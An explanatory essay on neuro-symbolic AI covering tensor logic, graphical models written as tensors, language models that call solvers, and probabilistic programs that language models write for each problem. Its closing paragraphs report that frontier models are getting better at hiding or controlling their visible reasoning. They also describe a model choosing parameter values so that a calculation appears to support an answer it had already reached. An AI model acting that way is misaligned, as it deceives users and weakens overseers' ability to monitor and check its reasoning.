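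DeepLog's main weakness is the level at which it places the layer. Its intermediate language is based on grounded first-order logic, so the high-level system has to replace the logical variables before passing the rules to DeepLog. For the addition of two digits, naive grounding produces 1,900 copies of one rule, although only five are relevant to a sum of 4. Grounding also hides the interchangeable objects that lifted inference relies on, because the rule that makes them interchangeable stays in the high-level system. DeepLog therefore standardizes the part of the system that Domingos considered too low for applications. The software also does not yet detect automatically when compiling a formula into an efficient circuit would help, so users still need to know something about inference.

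### An aunt as a matrix product

Domingos still wants one language for everything, and in 2025 he proposed tensor logic. Every statement in it is an equation between tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices (a vector has one and a matrix has two). The equations use Einstein summation, a notation from physics for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Domingos's version sums over every index that doesn't appear on the left-hand side.

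He noticed that a rule in Datalog, a simple relative of Prolog, is an Einstein summation followed by a threshold. His example is

Aunt(x, z) ← Sister(x, y), Parent(y, z)

which means that x is the aunt of z if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z. Each relation becomes a matrix with a 1 for every pair that is related and a 0 for every other pair, and the rule becomes

Aunt[x, z] = step(Sister[x, y] Parent[y, z])

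where step turns any positive number into 1. Suppose Carol is the sister of Bob, and the family records count her as the sister of his wife Ann too, but not of George. Carol's row in the Sister matrix is then (1, 1, 0), and the Parent matrix is:

| | Eve | Finn | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| George | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For Eve, the matrix product gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, because Carol is her aunt through both parents. It gives 1 for Finn and 0 for Hal. The threshold changes (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), so Carol is the aunt of Eve and Finn.

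A simple artificial neuron has the same form, Y = step(W[i] X[i]), with weights W and inputs X. Domingos writes a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in about a dozen such equations. Training is also simple. Apart from the nonlinear function, the derivative of a product with respect to one of its tensors is the product of the others, so the derivatives of a tensor logic program form another tensor logic program. The best argument for the language is that rules and networks don't need a connection between them if they are already the same kind of object.

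### Graphical models as tensors

A factor in a graphical model is a tensor with one index for each of its variables. For Holmes's alarm, we can write

Alarm[a] = Table[a, b, e] Burglary[b] Earthquake[e]

The indices b and e don't appear on the left, so the equation sums over them and gives 0.0161 as the probability of a ringing alarm. If we keep b on the left, the same product gives 0.0094 as the probability of a ringing alarm and a burglary together. Dividing this by 0.0161 gives the familiar 0.58.

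Domingos describes encoding a Bayesian network with one such equation per variable, which multiplies the parents' separate probabilities. This works for burglaries and earthquakes because they are independent, but it fails for rain and the sprinkler in Pearl's example because both depend on the season. Suppose a wet and a dry season are equally likely. Rain has probability 0.8 in the wet season and 0.2 in the dry one, and the sprinkler's probabilities are the reverse. Each has an overall probability of 0.5, so multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that neither wets the pavement. The correct probability is 0.16, which is lower because one of the two is likely in either season.

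To get this right, the program has to keep the season as an index until it has combined the rain and the sprinkler. In a large network, it has to keep many indices at once. Domingos's exact method rearranges the network into a tree of larger factors, which he acknowledges may be exponentially larger than the original model. Tensor logic therefore makes graphical models short to write but doesn't reduce the computation that inference requires, which was his reason for leaving Markov logic.

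In *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026) also use products and sums of tensors to calculate probabilities and to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas. They note the same limit, that these calculations are hard in general, and add that the efficient methods are forms of message passing, such as belief propagation.

### Reasoning with vectors

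Tensor logic's most original feature is a way to apply rules directly to vectors. In the simplest version, each object has a random unit vector, and a set is the sum of its members' vectors. To check whether house H1 is in a set, the program takes the dot product of their vectors. The result is close to 1 if H1 is in the set and close to 0 if it isn't, with a typical error of √(N/D) for a set of N objects in D dimensions. With a cutoff of one half and a set of 100 houses, the check is wrong about 6% of the time in 1,000 dimensions and about once in 3.5 million checks in 10,000 dimensions.

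Relations and rules can be stored in a similar way. If training gives similar objects similar vectors, a conclusion about one house partly carries over to others like it. A temperature setting is supposed to control how much carries over. Domingos writes that at a temperature of zero the program deduces only what follows from its rules, and that it cannot hallucinate as language models do.

The formula in his paper doesn't quite do this. At zero temperature, his function turns every positive number into 1, so two houses with a similarity of 0.3 would count as the same house. It needs a cutoff higher than the similarity between any two different objects. Even then, deduction would only protect against invalid steps, since a program that has learned a false fact will validly deduce false conclusions from it.

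Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran the first tests in *Implementing Tensor Logic*. They applied the rule about ancestors to a biblical family tree of 1,972 people and 1,727 parent-child links. After 74 rounds of matrix multiplication, the program had found all 33,945 ancestor-descendant pairs. This confirms the equivalence for Datalog, although existing Datalog programs can do the same job. Fewer than 1% of the matrix's 3.9 million entries ended up as 1, so most of the arithmetic involved zeros. Domingos suggests using a database engine for such sparse relations.

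The next test used learned vectors. The training data included each capital's country and each country's continent, but never linked a capital to a continent. The program multiplied the matrices for the two relations and found the right continent for all seven capitals that the paper lists.

Tensor logic's results were less impressive on a larger test, FB15k-237, which contains facts about 14,541 people, places, films and other things. The task is to rank the possible answers to a query, and a method scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Tensor logic averaged 0.307, compared with about 0.29 for an early method called TransE and 0.478 for the best recent ones. On 1,000 questions that required two steps, it averaged 0.335 and put the right answer first 24% of the time. Shah and Zadrozny aimed to check the mathematics rather than compete with the best methods.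 They tested only Datalog-style reasoning and list probabilistic reasoning among the open challenges, so there is still no experimental evidence that tensor logic is a good language for graphical models.

### Language models that call solvers

While researchers were designing these languages, language models began to connect learned representations to symbolic tools without using the languages. Marra and colleagues write that symbolic methods are already central to how companies develop frontier models, as tools for the models and as a source of training data.

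A language model can connect to a symbolic solver through text. The model reads a problem and writes it in a formal language, a separate program solves it, and the model reads the result. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) surveys many versions of this approach. LogicLM and LINC translate a problem into logical formulas for a solver, LLM+P writes a planning problem for a classical planner, and PAL writes a Python program and runs it to do the arithmetic.

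With text as the layer, nobody has to decide in advance which predicates the system will need or train a network for each. Any program that reads and writes text can use the layer, and a better solver can replace an old one without retraining the model. In terms of the hourglass theorem, text is an extremely weak specification, so it is easy to support but does not by itself guarantee that a formula is correct.

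Proof checkers can guarantee that every step of a proof is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean, a language that a program can check, by training on the checker's verdicts. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs came with Lean versions.

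The theorem also applies to the circuits that probabilistic inference depends on. It means that, over ordinary numbers, no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. The permanent adds up the weights of all the ways to assign n guests to n separate rooms, when each guest has a different weight for each room. For this problem, then, no better compiler of this kind will remove the rapid growth of circuits.

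These successes strongly support combining neural networks with logic, but they provide little evidence about probability. A proof is either valid or not, so checking it never requires weighing one piece of evidence against another.

Solvers can also become unnecessary for some tasks once they have produced training data. Yang and colleagues describe LoGiPT, a language model trained to imitate a logical solver's steps. The model can reason without calling the solver, but nothing checks its steps, so its reasoning is no longer guaranteed to be correct. A developer who needs correct answers every time still has to run the solver or a checker.

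### A new probabilistic program for each problem

Most everyday questions can't be settled by a proof. Holmes might hear his alarm on a night when the neighbours are letting off fireworks, but his network has no variable for fireworks. Someone would have to add one by hand, and then add another if there were a thunderstorm the next week.

Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, let a language model do this work. It reads a description of the situation, recalls what might be relevant and writes a small probabilistic program. A separate inference program then calculates the answers. For the fireworks, the language model might write that a burglary has probability 0.01 and sets off the alarm with probability 0.94, and that the fireworks independently set it off with probability 0.2. When the alarm rings, the probability of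 a burglary is then

(0.01 × 0.952) / (0.01 × 0.952 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.05

where 0.952 is the probability that at least one of the two causes sets off the alarm.

Wong and colleagues tested the idea on short stories about sporting contests. The stories included new details that a fixed model would have missed, and people judged, for example, how strong an athlete was or who would win. The system matched people's judgments more closely than the same language model alone, whether that model answered directly or reasoned in text first. The benefit therefore came from the explicit probabilistic model, not just the language model's knowledge. However, the study measured agreement with people, who can be wrong about probabilities, and covered only one type of story. Language models have also improved greatly since 2025.

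A probabilistic layer is still useful in systems built on language models. Language models usually answer questions about uncertain situations directly, without writing a probabilistic program. These direct answers have no joint distribution behind them, so a model's probability for a burglary may be inconsistent with its probability for a burglary given an alarm. Wong and colleagues' system keeps the probabilistic layer but has a language model write the program, which a statistician had to do with Stan and BUGS.

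This would remove two obstacles to using graphical models. The list of variables is no longer fixed, because the language model writes a new one for each problem. Inference also takes much less computation, since a program about one night and one house may have only five variables. BLOG, by contrast, put the unknown objects into one general model, and its largest applications needed specially designed algorithms.

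Writing a separate program for each problem does not guarantee consistency between problems. Suppose Holmes asks about his alarm in the morning and his insurance in the afternoon. The language model may assume a burglary rate of 1% in the first program and 3% in the second. Each program defines a proper joint distribution, but there may be no single distribution that fits both sets of answers. Holmes could ask the model to keep a shared file of rates and rules for all its programs, which would be a small knowledge base of the kind Domingos wanted people to write.

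### Errors that the solver can't catch

A solver reasons from the formula it receives, even if that formula misstates what the user meant. Suppose an insurance policy states that only houses with alarms qualify for a discount. The correct translation is Discount(h) ⇒ Alarm(h). If a language model instead writes Alarm(h) ⇒ Discount(h), the solver can prove that a house with an alarm gets a discount. The proof is valid, but the answer may be wrong because the policy may have other conditions. Yang and colleagues name consistent translation into formal language as a key challenge.

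LINC translates each problem several times and takes the most common answer. If each translation is right with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three is right with probability 0.90. But a word like "only" can cause the same mistake in all three translations, and then voting doesn't help.

Translation errors are easier to catch in mathematics because definitions are short and experts can read them. To trust the Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP, mathematicians need to check only that the formal statement means what it should, since Lean checks the rest. For AlphaProof, people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, which avoided relying on automatic translation. An insurance policy or a hospital's guidelines may be hundreds of pages long and use terms that nobody has defined precisely, so the translation may be the hardest part to check.

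Probabilities add another source of error, since a number can be wrong in a program whose structure is right. If the language model had guessed that fireworks set off the alarm with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, Holmes's probability of a burglary would have been 0.32 instead of 0.05. Both programs run without error messages and obey the laws of probability. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the last stage of training, but less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is old, but the result shows that training a model to be more helpful can make its probabilities worse. Where records exist, the program can estimate its numbers from them, as Markov logic does with its weights, but there may be no records for an unusual night.

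Text was also attractive as a layer because people can read it, but this advantage is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what appears in their reasoning when asked. A model that can work out the answer internally has less need to write a formal program, and the text it writes may leave out what determined the answer.

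A formal program can still help if the language model writes it before reaching an answer. The inference program then calculates Holmes's answer, and he can see every assumption in the calculation and change the ones he doubts. If the language model already has an answer, it can use whichever value for the fireworks, 0.2 or 0.02, gives that answer, and the calculation will appear to support a conclusion it didn't produce.
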